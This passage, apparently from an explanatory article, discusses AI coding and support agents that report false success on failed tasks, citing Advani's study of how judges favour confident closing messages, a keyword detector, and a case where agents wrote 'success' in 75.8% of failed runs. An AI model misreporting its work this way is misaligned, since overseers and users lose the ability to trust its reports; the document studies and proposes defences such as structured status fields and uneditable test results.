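When the judges compared an honest failure with a false success, they also rated the honest one as more of a failure in 70% to 82% of pairs, although both tasks had failed. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote honest closing messages in a confident style, which changed the verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. A supervising agent with the same weakness might send the honest carrier client back for more work and accept the silent fallback. If a company trained agents on such verdicts, they could learn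 to sound as if they had finished a task when they hadn't.

A simple program that looked for telltale words did better than the judges. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations in the sample, it found 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were false alarms. Advani had used patterns in the closing messages to label the false successes, which could have made them too easy for the program to find. Hiding the main trigger words barely changed the result, so the labeling probably isn't the whole explanation. The program did much worse when moved between airline and retail conversations, so a harness developer would need to train it on coding reports.

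A better approach is to let the recipient check the result. In Advani's telephone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the fix had worked, false success made up only 3% of failures, compared with 45% to 48% for airline and retail tasks. Advani hypothesizes that the customer's ability to check explains the difference, but only one set of tasks allowed it, and that set differed in other ways too.

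The candle shop's agents have no key, so a supervising agent can't check the carrier's prices either. It can at least pass the facts on in fixed fields, which are harder to lose in a summary than a sentence:

```json
{
  "part": "carrier client",
  "live_test": "never run",
  "blocked_by": ["no carrier key", "network blocks the carrier"],
  "checks_passed": ["runs", "types", "schema", "sample reply"],
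  "needed_from_owner": "a key that can only request prices",
  "next_check": "python try_carrier.py"
}
```

The harness can copy these fields unchanged into the final report and use `live_test`, like the status line, to decide whether the checkout counts as finished. It should also send `needed_from_owner` to the owner immediately, because a supervising agent can't create a carrier key.

An agent that is required to report a status may still report a false one. Advani also examined 1,879 failed runs in which coding agents had to write "success" or "fail" in a database, and the agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of them. Those agents used older models, and their instructions may have been less explicit than the ones that made the status line effective in the bank-balance test. Still, the agent that wrote the client shouldn't record whether the client works. Instead, `try_carrier.py` can write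 the result of the live test to a file that the harness doesn't let the agent edit.
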